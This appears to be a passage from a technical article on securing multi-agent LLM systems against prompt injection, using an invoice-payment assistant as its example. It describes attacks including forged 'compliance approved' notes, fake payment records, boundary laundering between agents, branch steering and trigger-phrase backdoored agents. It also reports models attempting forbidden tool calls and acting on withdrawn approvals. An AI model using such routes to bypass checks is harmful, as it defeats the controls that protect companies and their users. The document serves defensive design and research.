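One objection to fixed rules is that the same action can be right in one task and harmful in another. Adding a line to a shell configuration file is fine if the user asked for it, but it is also a common way to install malicious code. When Joos and Pradel replaced AgentBouncer's language model with automatic refusals, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 8.24% of its tasks. When KAIROS refused everything its rules couldn't approve, attack success stayed about the same, but task success without attacks fell from 85.1% to 42.7%.

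These results are strong evidence against using rules alone for open-ended work, but weaker evidence against a payment rule, because both systems had to judge a wide range of actions, most of which no company record describes. A company already keeps a record of what a payment's amount, account and order should be. Joos and Pradel suggest that fixed rules may be enough for tasks with a known pattern.

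Even for payments, the rule in the pseudocode doesn't cover every case. It wouldn't catch a real supplier billing for goods that never arrived, unless the company also recorded deliveries. It can't check whether a vague description on an invoice fits the order. The compliance agent can still help with such questions, and the gateway can require the agent's approval in addition to the rule.

As in KAIROS, the language model should be able to decide cases that the rules leave open but not overturn a refusal. Even if an attacker completely deceives the compliance agent, the gateway will pay only a known supplier, at the account on record, for an open order and up to the amount of that order. The attacker would need to be that supplier, or have access to its bank account, to gain from the payment.

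This arrangement also helps when the employee's request itself gives authority to a document, as in "Pay the invoices that arrived this morning." A model might reasonably infer that the employee wanted to use the account number on the invoice, but the payment rule would compare that number with the supplier's record. In the test with rewritten injections, the attacks that got past KAIROS targeted tasks of this kind. They succeeded because the model treated the document's instructions as part of what the user wanted.

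### The cost of false alarms

The other common objection is that putting a check before every sensitive action will block too much legitimate work. This is a serious problem for classifiers, which are models that label each message as safe or unsafe.

Suppose a classifier reads every message between agents and wrongly stops 2.3% of the harmless ones. If a workflow has n messages and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the false alarm rate for one message. For 15 messages:

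1 − 0.977¹⁵ ≈ 0.29

The classifier would therefore stop about 29% of harmless workflows. To stop no more than 1%, it would need a false alarm rate of about 0.07% per message.

Real errors probably aren't independent. If an unusual supplier name triggers the classifier once, it may do so each time an agent repeats the name, so the alarms would be concentrated in fewer workflows. At the extreme, the same 2.3% of workflows would cause all the alarms, and only those workflows would stop. A developer should therefore measure false alarms for whole workflows as well as for single messages. Tether also has a 2.3% false alarm rate on one of its two benchmarks, but that rate is already for complete runs, so it shouldn't be compounded across messages.

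Attacks are also rare, so most alarms are false even if the classifier is good. Suppose a company runs 10,000 workflows of 15 messages each, and 10 of them contain an attack. If the classifier's errors are independent, it would stop about 2,940 harmless workflows. Even if it caught all 10 attacks, only about 1 in 295 stopped workflows would contain an attack. An employee who has to review every stopped workflow will soon start approving them without looking, which is how Microsoft's testers got past human reviewers.

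Joos and Pradel found a severe version of this problem when they tested Llama Guard 4, a general safety classifier, on a coding agent. When it checked only the initial prompt, it blocked no harmless prompts, but 84.12% of attacks succeeded. Checking every tool call reduced attack success to 11.47%, but blocked 71.57% of harmless calls, and the agent completed just 1.18% of its tasks when there was no attack. A detector trained specifically to find injected instructions did better in tests by Hempel and colleagues, but it still reduced task success without attacks from 82.7% to 40.1%.

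A false alarm doesn't always stop the work. AgentBouncer wrongly denied at least one operation in 3.42% of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25% of harmless calls failed as a result. It denies individual operations, such as looking up a username, and many programs can continue without them. But a payment workflow can't achieve its purpose if the payment is refused.

### Why a few exact rules can work better

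An exact rule at the payment gateway avoids much of this overhead because it runs once per payment, however many messages the agents exchange. The check is also narrower, since the rule only compares two account numbers, while a classifier has to judge whether some text might be an attack. An attacker can keep rewording an invoice until the classifier accepts it, but rewording won't make the account number match.

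When the rule raises a false alarm, someone can usually find the cause. For example, if the supplier has changed banks, correcting the record fixes every later payment. A classifier's mistakes are harder to correct, and its answers can vary. Sistla and colleagues ran the automatic reviewer in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on the same runs as Tether and found that the reviewer could give different verdicts on the same run.

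With its default settings, the reviewer caught 91.6% of attacks and stopped 9.7% of harmless runs. When the researchers gave it Tether's written policy, it stopped 3.5% of harmless runs, fewer than Tether's 4.7%, but it also caught fewer attacks, 89.2%. Tether caught every attack, but the comparison favours Tether because it includes only attacks within Tether's scope.

Exact rules can still block harmless actions and miss attacks. Joos and Pradel tested a set of fixed rules that included a ban on running Python, which coding agents use constantly. The rules made about a quarter of harmless tool calls fail, and 28.82% of attacks still succeeded. Even a carefully written rule may contain an error. In the airline tests, all 161 of the cancellation gate's blocks were correct, but 40 of the baggage gate's 42 blocks were wrong. A developer can find such errors by running a new rule on past payments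 before letting it block anything.

A classifier may still detect something that no rule covers, such as a specialist agent that starts giving instructions to the orchestrator. Letting it flag messages but not block them would avoid stopping 29% of workflows. The gateway could then hold a payment for review only if the workflow contains a flagged message and the amount is large enough to justify someone's time.

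## Limiting the routes an orchestrator can choose

Some judgements are too imprecise to write as rules for a payment gateway, so the compliance agent still has to make them. To make sure every invoice reaches this agent, the developer can restrict the orchestrator's routing decisions. Here are five ways to do this, from most to least restrictive.

| Option | What the model still decides | When it fits |
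|---|---|---|
| A workflow fixed in code | At most, which workflow to start | Nearly every task needs the same steps |
| A table of permitted hand-offs | The next agent, from those the table allows at that point | The order of the checks is known, but tasks need retries and detours |
| A plan made before reading | The whole route, based only on the user's request | Requests vary, but each one shows which steps it needs |
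| Typed results only | The next agent in each round, based on numbers and fixed codes | The next step depends on findings that fit into a few fields |
| A router that ignores agent descriptions | Any agent, based on the request | Outsiders can add agents to the system |

### A workflow fixed in code

In the invoice assistant, a developer could replace the orchestrator's model with a short program that runs the reader, ledger, compliance and payment agents in that order. The program would read the compliance verdict from a separate field and stop unless the verdict was an approval. Text in an invoice couldn't add, remove or reorder steps, but an agent could still misuse its tools during its turn, as in the fixed-order teams that Triedman and colleagues attacked.

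A model can still choose among several fixed workflows. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) calls this the action-selector pattern. For example, the model could read an employee's request and select "pay new invoices" or "list unpaid invoices". The workflow's results never go back to the model, so an invoice can't influence the selection. A dishonest employee could request the wrong workflow, but each workflow would include its own checks.

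But the program can handle only the cases somebody wrote down, so an employee would have to deal with the rest. If most invoices are ordinary, that may be little work, and the company may not need an orchestrator.

### A table of permitted hand-offs

A developer can restrict the orchestrator by removing connections between agents. But if every specialist agent reports back to a central orchestrator, this can't ensure that the compliance check runs before a payment. The orchestrator needs a connection to the payment agent for legitimate payments, and it can use that connection before the compliance check as well as after it.

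The permitted hand-offs therefore have to depend on what has already happened. For a single invoice, the table could look like this:

| Last recorded event | Agents the orchestrator may call next |
|---|---|
| The employee made the request | Reader |
| The reader returned an invoice | Reader, ledger agent |
| The ledger agent found a matching order | Reader, compliance agent |
| The ledger agent found no matching order | Reader |
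| The compliance agent approved the payment | Payment agent |
| The compliance agent refused or failed to run | None |
| The payment agent replied | None |

The orchestrator may also stop at any point, which at worst leaves a bill unpaid. Ordinary code records each event and checks the table before it starts an agent. The reader can't run after an approval, because a second attachment could change the details that the compliance agent approved. If the reader runs again before the approval, the ledger and compliance agents have to run again too.

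Suppose an invoice contains a note claiming that compliance has already approved it:

1. The reader repeats the note in its reply. The code records only that the reader returned an invoice.
2. The orchestrator's model accepts the note as an approval and names the payment agent.
3. The code finds that only the reader and the ledger agent are available at this point.
4. It leaves the payment agent switched off, logs the refused choice and sends the model a fixed message listing the two available agents.
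5. The model names the ledger agent, and the invoice continues towards the compliance check.

The model can safely choose again here because every remaining route to the payment agent passes through compliance. The code should still limit the number of rounds, since an attacker could keep the orchestrator calling the reader. A reviewer can apply the deletion test to the table by removing the approval row, which makes the payment agent unreachable. But the table controls only hand-offs, so the company still needs the gateway in case another agent can reach the bank.

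*Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* presents ControlValve, which generates a graph of permitted hand-offs and enforces it on every run, along with rules about the context. The paper attributes the weakness of model-based checks partly to the checking model's incomplete view of the run. Checking whether a hand-off is in the graph doesn't require a model's judgement. A person should still review a generated graph, because the code will enforce any mistakes in it.

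### A plan made before reading

If requests vary too much for one table, a model can write the route for each request, as long as it finishes before any agent reads an outsider's text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this plan-then-execute. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send his boss today's schedule. The assistant plans to read the calendar and then email the schedule to the boss's address. Text planted in the calendar could alter the body of the email but couldn't add another email or change the recipient.

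Magentic-One treats its plan only as a hint, so the plan doesn't give this protection. *PlanGuard* (2026) enforces its plan more strictly by comparing every tool call with a reference plan, written by a planner that has no access to outside data. An exact text match would block harmless calls that are worded differently from the plan.

According to *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), Progent uses the trusted request to generate a policy with only the permissions the task needs, then enforces that policy on later tool calls. If the request only asks for a report, the policy could block the bank tool. But a list of permitted tools doesn't set the order in which they're called, so by itself it wouldn't stop the orchestrator from paying an invoice before calling the compliance agent.

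Even when a plan is strictly enforced, injected text can still change the arguments of a planned step. For example, the compliance agent might run as planned but receive a false delivery date that the reader agent copied from the invoice.

The plan can also be wrong from the start if the user's request is malicious. If an employee types or pastes in a false claim of approval, the planner might leave out the compliance agent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that plan-then-execute doesn't stop injections in the user's prompt. Their context-minimisation pattern deletes the prompt once the model has turned it into an action, such as a database query. This prevents the prompt from influencing the final reply, but it wouldn't add a missing check to the plan.

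Ordinary code can catch this omission by applying the deletion test to the plan before it runs and rejecting any plan that can reach a payment without a compliance approval. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) lists being able to inspect a plan before it runs as one advantage of making the plan explicit.

### How CaMeL separates control from data

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, turns the plan into a program. It builds on the dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes the program. A quarantined model, which has no tools, processes untrusted text when the program calls for it. For the invoice assistant, a simplified program might be:

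```
invoices = reader("invoices that arrived this morning")

for invoice in invoices:
    order = ledger(invoice.order_number)
    verdict = compliance(invoice, order)
    if verdict == "approve":
        pay(order.id, invoice.amount, order.account)
```

The privileged model writes all of this before the reader opens a file, and never receives the contents of `invoice`. If the order number is in the text of an email, the program can call the quarantined model to extract it and store it in a variable. Injected text can change the values in the variables, but it can't add a payment or remove the line that calls the compliance agent.

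CaMeL also restricts which data each tool call can use. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a security policy before each tool call. A policy could forbid payments to an account number that came from an invoice. The program above would satisfy this policy because it takes the account number from the order.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) calls these policies "temporally local" and points out that CaMeL has no explicit language for rules that cover a whole run. A developer may therefore find it awkward to write a policy that compliance must always come before payment, and would do better to check the program itself. That check can also be hard to automate. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that CaMeL's restricted Python still has features, such as dynamic typing, that make a program hard to analyse without running it.

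### Protecting the connections between agents

CaMeL was designed for a single agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that a multi-agent system can remain vulnerable even when every agent runs CaMeL, because one agent's untrusted data can become another agent's instructions.

They demonstrated this with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, all using GPT-5.2. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to send the data to an outside email address. The orchestrator and the database agent ran the same programs they would have run without the attack. But the orchestrator's program inserted the summary into its message to the notification agent, whose privileged model treated the whole message as a trusted request. That model wrote a program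 that sent the Slack message and also emailed the data to the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". They prove that it can affect any hierarchy of two or more agents in which at least one tool returns untrusted data. The proof assumes that a user can ask any agent to call one tool and then use the result in a call to another. An agent that reads untrusted data can then include it in an instruction to an agent below it, or return it to the agent above, which may include it in its next instruction. The proof shows only that some request can cause the problem. In five trials, using CaMeL in each agent was enough to stop Naik and colleagues' attack on a database of social security numbers.

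The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each call between agents into a message of trusted instructions and a separate set of variables for any data that came from tools. The interpreter rejects a message that depends on a tool's output. In the invoice assistant, the payment agent's privileged model would receive only an instruction to pay the attached order, and its program would read the variables when it ran.

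The researchers tested five models on MultiAgentDojo, which adapts the AgentDojo benchmark to teams of agents, and on AssetOpsBench, which has industrial maintenance tasks. The three figures in each cell are the results without CaMeL, with CaMeL in each agent, and with multi-CaMeL.

| Model | Attack success, MultiAgentDojo | Task success without attacks, MultiAgentDojo | Task success, AssetOpsBench |
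|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 69.1% / 53.6% / 52.6% | 88.4% / 67.0% / 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 86.6% / 73.2% / 66.0% | 87.5% / 82.1% / 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% / 0.5% / 0.0% | 78.4% / 38.1% / 24.7% | 81.2% / 64.3% / 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% / 0.4% / 0.0% | 76.3% / 42.3% / 26.8% | 75.9% / 55.4% / 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 27.8% / 13.4% / 7.2% | 64.3% / 20.5% / 26.8% |

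Average attack success fell from 12.9% to 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and to 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past CaMeL in individual agents used boundary laundering. But the attacks came from a fixed benchmark and didn't adapt to the defence. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without CaMeL, so this benchmark can't measure whether CaMeL makes it safer. A better argument for multi-CaMeL than these scores is that its protection doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack.

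Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the cost as modest for the strongest models. This is fair for the step from CaMeL in each agent to multi-CaMeL, but less so for the total. GPT-5.5 lost 20.6 percentage points on MultiAgentDojo, nearly a quarter of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. Claude Fable 5 lost a similar amount on AssetOpsBench. (On MultiAgentDojo it also refused many harmless tasks. On the 45 tasks without refusals, multi-CaMeL reduced its success rate from 91.1% to 84.4%.)

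Most of the failures occurred because the program had to choose a route before it had any data. Sometimes a result showed that the task needed another step, but the program had no branch for it. In other cases, a specialist agent returned data for nearby dates when it couldn't find data for the requested ones, and the program used it without detecting the mismatch. The ledger agent could also return the closest order when there was no exact match, so the program should check that the order numbers match before continuing.

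CaMeL's implementation also has a security gap because its interpreter can miss when an untrusted value indirectly changes a variable by determining which branch runs. The variable then keeps its trusted label and could end up in a message to another agent. The design covers only hierarchies in which each agent has one parent, so it doesn't yet apply to agents that hand control to one another freely.

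### Steering a plan with many branches

Planning in advance is harder when an agent operates a computer through its screen, because the planner can't know which windows or pop-ups will appear. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to such agents by having the privileged model write a plan with a branch for each situation it could foresee. Their plans averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo.

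The paper reports that this design retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models, counting a task as complete if any of five attempts succeeds. That figure comes from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had apparently completed without the defence. With a single attempt, the protected agent completed 28.4% of them.

More branches also give an attacker more existing routes to choose from. Foerster and colleagues call this kind of attack "branch steering". They placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. Without adding anything to the plan, this led the agent to follow the branch meant for real cookie notices and click through to the attacker's site. Checking the page's underlying code stopped the attack for one type of advertisement but not another, and a second model couldn't reliably tell fake notices from real ones without disrupting legitimate work.

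If the invoice assistant's plan had a refunds branch that skipped the check, it would have the same weakness as an unchecked refunds agent, even if the plan ran exactly as written. Every branch that can end in a payment needs the check, which is another reason to apply the deletion test to the plan.

*AgentDyn* (2026) suggests that the usual benchmarks understate how much defences reduce an agent's flexibility. It compares five defences, including some that don't fix a plan, on AgentDojo and on a new set of more open-ended tasks. Undefended GPT-4o completed around 50% of tasks under attack on both benchmarks. Most of the defences kept task success above 50% on AgentDojo, but every defence that used GPT-4o fell far below the undefended model on the open-ended tasks. The best of the five, a model specially trained to resist injection, dropped from about 80% on AgentDojo to 53.4% on the open-ended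 tasks.

*ActGuard* (2026) plans only one step ahead to keep more flexibility. Each time the agent acts, it also predicts which tools it might use next, and ActGuard compares the next call with that prediction. A call to an unexpected tool gets closer scrutiny but isn't automatically blocked. The agent makes the prediction before seeing the latest result, so an injection in that result can't influence it. But the agent makes later predictions after reading the injection, so an attacker who can wait a step may be able to influence those.

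The drop in task success may help explain slow adoption. In a sponsored article in SC Media in 2026, an author from the security company Sophos wrote that no mainstream agent product had adopted CaMeL or the dual LLM pattern.

### An orchestrator that sees only typed results

Some tasks need decisions that depend on what the agents find. The orchestrator can still make these decisions round by round if the agents that read untrusted content send it only typed results, meaning values in a format that ordinary code can check. The reader could return four fields:

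| Field | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Status | "Read", "unreadable" or "not an invoice" |
| Supplier | A number from the company's supplier list |
| Order | A six-digit number |
| Amount | A positive number with at most two decimals |

The code would reject anything else. The description of the goods would stay in a variable that the compliance agent can open but the orchestrator can't. A fake error message like the ones Triedman and colleagues planted would reach the orchestrator only as "unreadable". The orchestrator would also miss useful explanations, such as that the file needs a password, which the supplier sent in a separate email.

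Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a simple version of this approach, the map-reduce pattern. In their example, a separate model examines each file and returns only whether it is an invoice. Another model then emails all the matching files to the accounting department. An injection in a malicious file can get that file included, but it can't make the second model send other files to an attacker.

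Typed results prevent the attacker from writing instructions to the orchestrator, but the values can still be false. For example, if the orchestrator called the compliance agent only for amounts above 1,000 euros, it would skip the check when the reader agent misreported 1,840 euros as 840. A developer can prevent this by combining typed results with a table of permitted hand-offs that requires an approval before any hand-off to the payment agent, regardless of the values.

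Foerster and colleagues tested a related system, Microsoft's Fides, which chooses one action at a time while hiding the tools' outputs from its planner. Fides completed 33.3% of 60 computer tasks when given one attempt and 66.7% in at least one of five attempts. CaMeL completed 41.7% and 65.0%, so planning step by step had no clear advantage. Fides also used 29.6 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as an undefended agent, compared with 1.88 times for CaMeL, because it sent the full history to the planner at every step. Fides might do better with typed results, which would give its planner more information.

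### A router that ignores agent descriptions

The least restrictive option leaves every agent available but stops agents from influencing the choice through their descriptions. *Linguistic Firewall* (Alsheich, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) proposes a router called ANTAP (Automatic Non-Textual Agent Picker) that chooses agents by their measured performance. ANTAP would suit a company that lets outside developers add agents.

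ANTAP is set up in three steps and then chooses an agent for each request:

1. Every agent answers the same N trusted test questions. It scores +1 on a question if its answer is correct and it makes no unauthorised tool calls, and −1 otherwise.
2. A separate model converts each question into an embedding, a list of d numbers that represents its meaning. Questions with similar meanings have similar embeddings.
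3. ANTAP fits a linear map that predicts each agent's score from a question's embedding.
4. For a new request, ANTAP computes the embedding, predicts every agent's score and selects the agent with the highest one.

To fit the map, let Q be the N × d matrix of question embeddings and Y the K × N matrix of scores for K agents. The map is

W = Y(QQᵀ + λI)⁻¹Q

where λ, which Alsheich and colleagues set to 1, keeps the weights from becoming too large. For a request with embedding z, the predicted scores are s = Wz. An agent's description appears nowhere in this calculation, so an instruction hidden there can't affect the result.

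The main experiment fitted the map on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and tested it on other MMLU questions. Four of the five agents were honest, and the fifth had an injection in its description. An AutoGen router that reads agents' descriptions selected the malicious agent 75.3% of the time, compared with 0.2% for ANTAP.

This comparison may overstate how well ANTAP would work in practice. The AutoGen router ran on a small model with 3 billion parameters, which may be easier to manipulate than a current frontier model. The malicious agent also failed every question, so ANTAP had learned to predict that it would fail on any subject. EmbedLLM, another router that uses embeddings, selected the malicious agent 5.8% of the time, which suggests that most of the improvement comes from not using descriptions.

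A more capable attacker would build an agent that performs well in testing and misbehaves later. Alsheich and colleagues tested agents that misbehaved when a request contained a trigger phrase, and ANTAP selected them for at most 2.4% of triggered requests. But half of the questions used to fit the map contained the trigger, so the map already reflected the bad behaviour. When the researchers removed those questions, the rate was still at most 4.6%, but these agents also answered ordinary questions poorly. The experiments don't show how often ANTAP would select a competent agent whose trigger nobody knows.

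ANTAP did much worse on AgentHarm, a set of harmful requests. All the agents were honest in this test, and an attack succeeded if the router chose one that complied with the request. The attacker knew how the router worked and added up to 16 words to each request to change the request's embedding. ANTAP chose a compliant agent 55% to 63% of the time, depending on the number of added words. EmbedLLM did so more than 86% of the time when the attacker added three or more words.

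The paper gives conflicting results for the same test without added words. Its table gives 54.55% for ANTAP, 64.20% for EmbedLLM and 67.61% for AutoGen, while the text gives 64.77%, 69.89% and 94.32%. The discussion of the adaptive attack uses the table's figures for ANTAP and EmbedLLM, so those are probably correct. In both sets of figures, ANTAP sent more than half of the harmful requests to an agent that complied, even without an adaptive attack. ANTAP had only 32 examples of harmful requests to learn from, so more examples might improve the result.

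These experiments measure how often a router selects a bad agent, not how often it leaves out a check. ANTAP could leave out the compliance agent without any attack, because it looks for the one agent most likely to succeed at the request. For "pay this invoice", that would probably be the payment agent. A developer who uses ANTAP should therefore let it choose only among the agents that the hand-off table permits at that point. The developer should also compute the embedding from the employee's request alone, since including text from the invoice could let an attacker influence the choice.

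## Making each step verify that the check approved this action

A table of permitted hand-offs can ensure that the compliance agent runs before the payment agent. The payment gateway also needs an approval record to confirm that the payment it is about to send is the one compliance approved. Only the compliance agent should be able to write or alter that record.

### Why "compliance approved" proves nothing

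Anyone whose text reaches the orchestrator's conversation can write that compliance has approved a payment. Amit (2026), in *From Recon to Free Flights*, shows this problem with a fictional travel assistant. Its instructions forbid it to book a flight without a successful payment on record, but it looks for that payment in the conversation. An attacker who has learned this rule can add a fake payment result, and the assistant books the flight for free. Amit proposes that the booking tool itself look up the transaction in the payment database.

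*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) measured how models respond to a forged record in their context. GPT-4.1-mini attempted the forbidden tool call in 99.4% of tests, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.1 attempted it every time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. Code outside the models rejected every call that lacked a valid token, so none of the attempts succeeded.

A filter for injected text is unlikely to help. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested two of Meta's detectors on 8,400 emails, in pairs that differed by a single clause. One email in each pair claimed some authority and the other was neutral. The detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

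### What the record contains

Suppose the compliance agent approves a payment of 4,800 euros to supplier A. The record needs these fields:

| Field | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Action and arguments | Pay 4,800.00 euros to supplier A, account ending 4417, order 207731 | An approval for one payment works for another |
| Task | Invoice 0392 | An approval from one task works in another |
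| Checker | Compliance service | Some other agent's approval counts |
| Rule version | Payment rules, version 12 | An approval survives a tightening of the rules |
| Expiry | 10:30, half an hour after the approval | An old approval works after the facts have changed |
| Record number | 58213, valid once | One approval pays twice |
| Signature | Computed from all the fields above | Anyone can write or edit a record |

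The record can contain the arguments themselves or their hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any argument changes. With H as the hash function and K as the signing key:

h = H(action, order, supplier, account, amount, currency)

signature = Sign(K, h, task, checker, rule version, expiry, record number)

K should be a private key. The gateway has the matching public key, which can verify a signature but can't create one. Ordinary code that reads the compliance verdict should hold the private key where no agent can access it, including the compliance agent's own model. *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (2026) describes the same separation in a reporting workflow, where agents propose actions but can't create signatures or bypass the verifier.

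The code also has to convert the arguments to a standard form before hashing them, so that "4800" and "4,800.00" give the same result. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested tool-specific standard forms on 324 pairs of equivalent calls. The share of pairs that the system failed to recognise as equivalent fell from 13.9% to 0.9%. The system never treated two calls as equivalent in another 324 pairs whose calls had different effects.

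An approval token is dangerous if it proves only that somebody approved something. *When Approval Becomes Execution* (2026) describes a document service that denied ordinary access to confidential files but released them when the request included an approval token. The paper found no evidence that the token was limited to a specific requester, document, action, recipient and purpose.

All the fields must also come from the same approval. Suppose a supplier revises an invoice. Compliance approves the revision and then withdraws that approval, while the approval of the original remains valid. A gateway that checks separately for a valid approval and for an approval of the current version would find both, although no valid approval covers the current version. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) calls this "evidence pooling" and proves that requiring one complete approval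 prevents it, provided the services that issue approvals are honest and never reuse an identifier.

### From approval to payment

The record passes through four steps:

1. **Issue.** If the compliance agent's verdict field contains an approval, ordinary code copies the details from the payment request that the agent judged and signs the record.
2. **Presentation.** The payment agent sends the record to the gateway along with its payment request. It can carry the record but can't edit it without invalidating the signature.
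3. **Verification.** The gateway computes the hash of the payment it is about to send and compares it with the record. It also checks the other fields and the signature, and applies the payment rule as before.
4. **Spending.** In one database transaction, the gateway marks the record as used and commits the payment. Only then does it contact the bank.

Compliance approves the 4,800-euro payment at 10:00. The supplier has received nothing else in the past 30 days, so the payment doesn't need a person's approval. The gateway then receives these requests:

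| Time | Request | Gateway's response |
|---|---|---|
| 10:04 | 4,800 euros to an account ending 9902 | Refuses, because the hash doesn't match |
| 10:06 | 4,800 euros to the account ending 4417 | Pays and marks the record as used |
| 10:09 | The same payment with the same record | Refuses, because the record is already used |

If the payment agent had first presented the record at 10:45, the gateway would have refused because the record expired at 10:30.

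The changed account number at 10:04 came from a second attachment that the reader opened after the approval. The payment rule would normally catch this too, but an attacker may also have changed the account number in the company's records. The rule would then accept the account ending 9902, but verification would fail because the approval was for 4417. If the attacker had changed the records before compliance looked at them, the approval would contain the wrong account and verification would succeed.

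The payment rule also catches most duplicates because it limits the total paid for each order. It would miss a duplicate if the order covered several deliveries and had enough money left.

Unless the gateway checks with the compliance service again before paying, it will accept a withdrawn approval until the approval expires. A shorter approval lifetime reduces this risk, but more of the legitimate payments will then need a second approval.

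### Single use needs a memory

Rejecting a used record doesn't stop an agent from getting a new one for the same payment. Suppose the bank sends the money but its confirmation is lost. The payment agent asks for approval again, receives a record with a new number, and pays the invoice a second time without reusing a record.

Xu and colleagues call this "semantic replay". They tested agents from three model families on 282 high-risk actions with uncertain outcomes. In 39.8% of 10,152 runs, the agent proposed an equivalent action again, which created the conditions for semantic replay. The rate was 58% after a lost confirmation and 46% after a timeout.

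CapLease stores each approval in a database, indexed by the action and the decision that authorised it, and returns the existing record if the request is repeated. Before the tool runs, CapLease marks the record as "prepared" and gives the action a permanent number that any retry must reuse, like the payment number at the gateway. The database steps took 0.92 milliseconds on average. In the invoice assistant, the code that issues records should also return the existing record if compliance approves the same invoice again.

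Xu and colleagues also built a version in which the agent carries only a reference and the server keeps the record. It prevented replay equally well. A company that runs both the compliance service and the gateway could therefore store unsigned approvals in a protected database. Signatures are more useful when the record has to pass through agents or systems that the gateway doesn't trust.

Neither version can correct false information from a source it trusts. When the researchers labelled tools that change things as read-only, 9,302 of 9,584 attack cases succeeded.

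### Approvals that don't cover what runs

These problems also occur in widely used products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published vulnerabilities, all since fixed, in Cursor, Claude Code and the open-source agent OpenClaw. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval didn't cover, even though nothing had changed since the approval was given. In one of these, Cursor showed the user a command but hid some of its arguments. In the other five vulnerabilities, the product kept relying on an approval after a relevant change. For example, OpenClaw ran an approved script after someone had rewritten its contents.

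Agent frameworks differ in how they match approvals to actions. According to Santos-Grueiro, LangChain matches them by position in the list of pending calls, while OpenHands runs every pending action once the user confirms. Neither rereads the approval policy or outside state when the tool runs. OpenAI's Agents SDK looks for a decision tied to the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments, so it would catch a changed account number.

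Telling the model to respect withdrawn approvals isn't enough. Santos-Grueiro gave agents that instruction, then withdrew an approval or changed something it depended on during the task. Without a notice of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the unauthorised action in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. With a timely notice, the figures fell to 1 and 0. Both models mostly obeyed the rule when they knew it applied, but they needed the notice to know. The gateway can check the current facts without one.

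Checking that a call exactly matches its approval can still miss a side effect. In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) tested Claude Code with approval for one exact command to save changes to a code repository. The repository contained a script that ran automatically and added other edited files to the save. In 9 of 20 runs, the command saved an edit that the approval didn't cover. Wang's signed token, which records seven fields including the arguments and an expiry time, made no significant difference because the command matched the approval exactly. The token did stop an agent from using somebody else's approval.

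An approval that contained only "pay order 207731" would have a similar gap, because the attacker could change the account after the approval but before the gateway looked it up.

### What Agenra proves

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a system that checks and uses up approvals before a tool runs, and proves some of the system's properties. The application writes a policy before the task begins, and a monitor checks every tool call against it. The core of the monitor is written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. In the main example, an agent has to send the public part of a confidential report to Alice, once.

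An approval in Agenra covers one exact call. It contains the operation, the arguments and the identity of each stored value that the call uses. If the agent creates an identical summary again, the new copy has a new identity and needs a new approval. The monitor keeps a set Π of issued approvals and a set U of used ones, and a protected call needs a matching approval in Π \ U, meaning one that is issued but unused. There are three possible outcomes:

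- If no approval matches, the monitor rejects the call.
- If an approval matches but the call breaks another rule, the monitor rejects the call and leaves the approval unused. A reviewer therefore can't override the ban on sending the confidential report.
- If the call passes every check, the monitor moves the approval to U and then runs the tool. The approval remains used even if the tool fails.

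Shivakumar and colleagues prove that every protected call that reaches its tool has used up an approval for exactly that call, and that no approval is used for two calls. The proof assumes that all protected calls go through the monitor, which handles them one at a time, and that only trusted code issues approvals. They also prove other properties, each of which depends on something outside the proof:

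| Proved property | What still has to be right |
|---|---|
| Each protected call uses up its own matching approval | The reviewer's judgement and the code that issues approvals |
| An argument came from the tool that the policy requires | That tool's behaviour and the policy's choice of tool |
| The permitted recipient came from the designated directory | The address in the directory |
| A certified change to the permissions keeps every previously allowed workflow working | The decision that the new permissions are safe |

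The Python code that translates policies and runs the tools also remains trusted. The monitor checks that an approval exists and is unused, but it can't verify that the reviewer was right to give it.

Agenra requires a new approval and enough remaining quota to retry a failed call. When the researchers raised the limit on sending the report from one to two, the monitor correctly allowed a second send with a new approval. CapLease instead retries under the original approval and number, which is better for a payment that may already have gone through.

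Agenra's main trials used a policy without approvals, so the live tests don't show how well its approvals work. In those trials, an unprotected Qwen model sent the confidential report in 15 of 20 attacks. Agenra blocked every attempt to send it, but the agent completed only 5 of the 20 attacked tasks with or without Agenra. Separate tests of the approval mechanism, which used a simulated reviewer, confirmed that the monitor rejects reused approvals.

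### Does signing every message stop injection?

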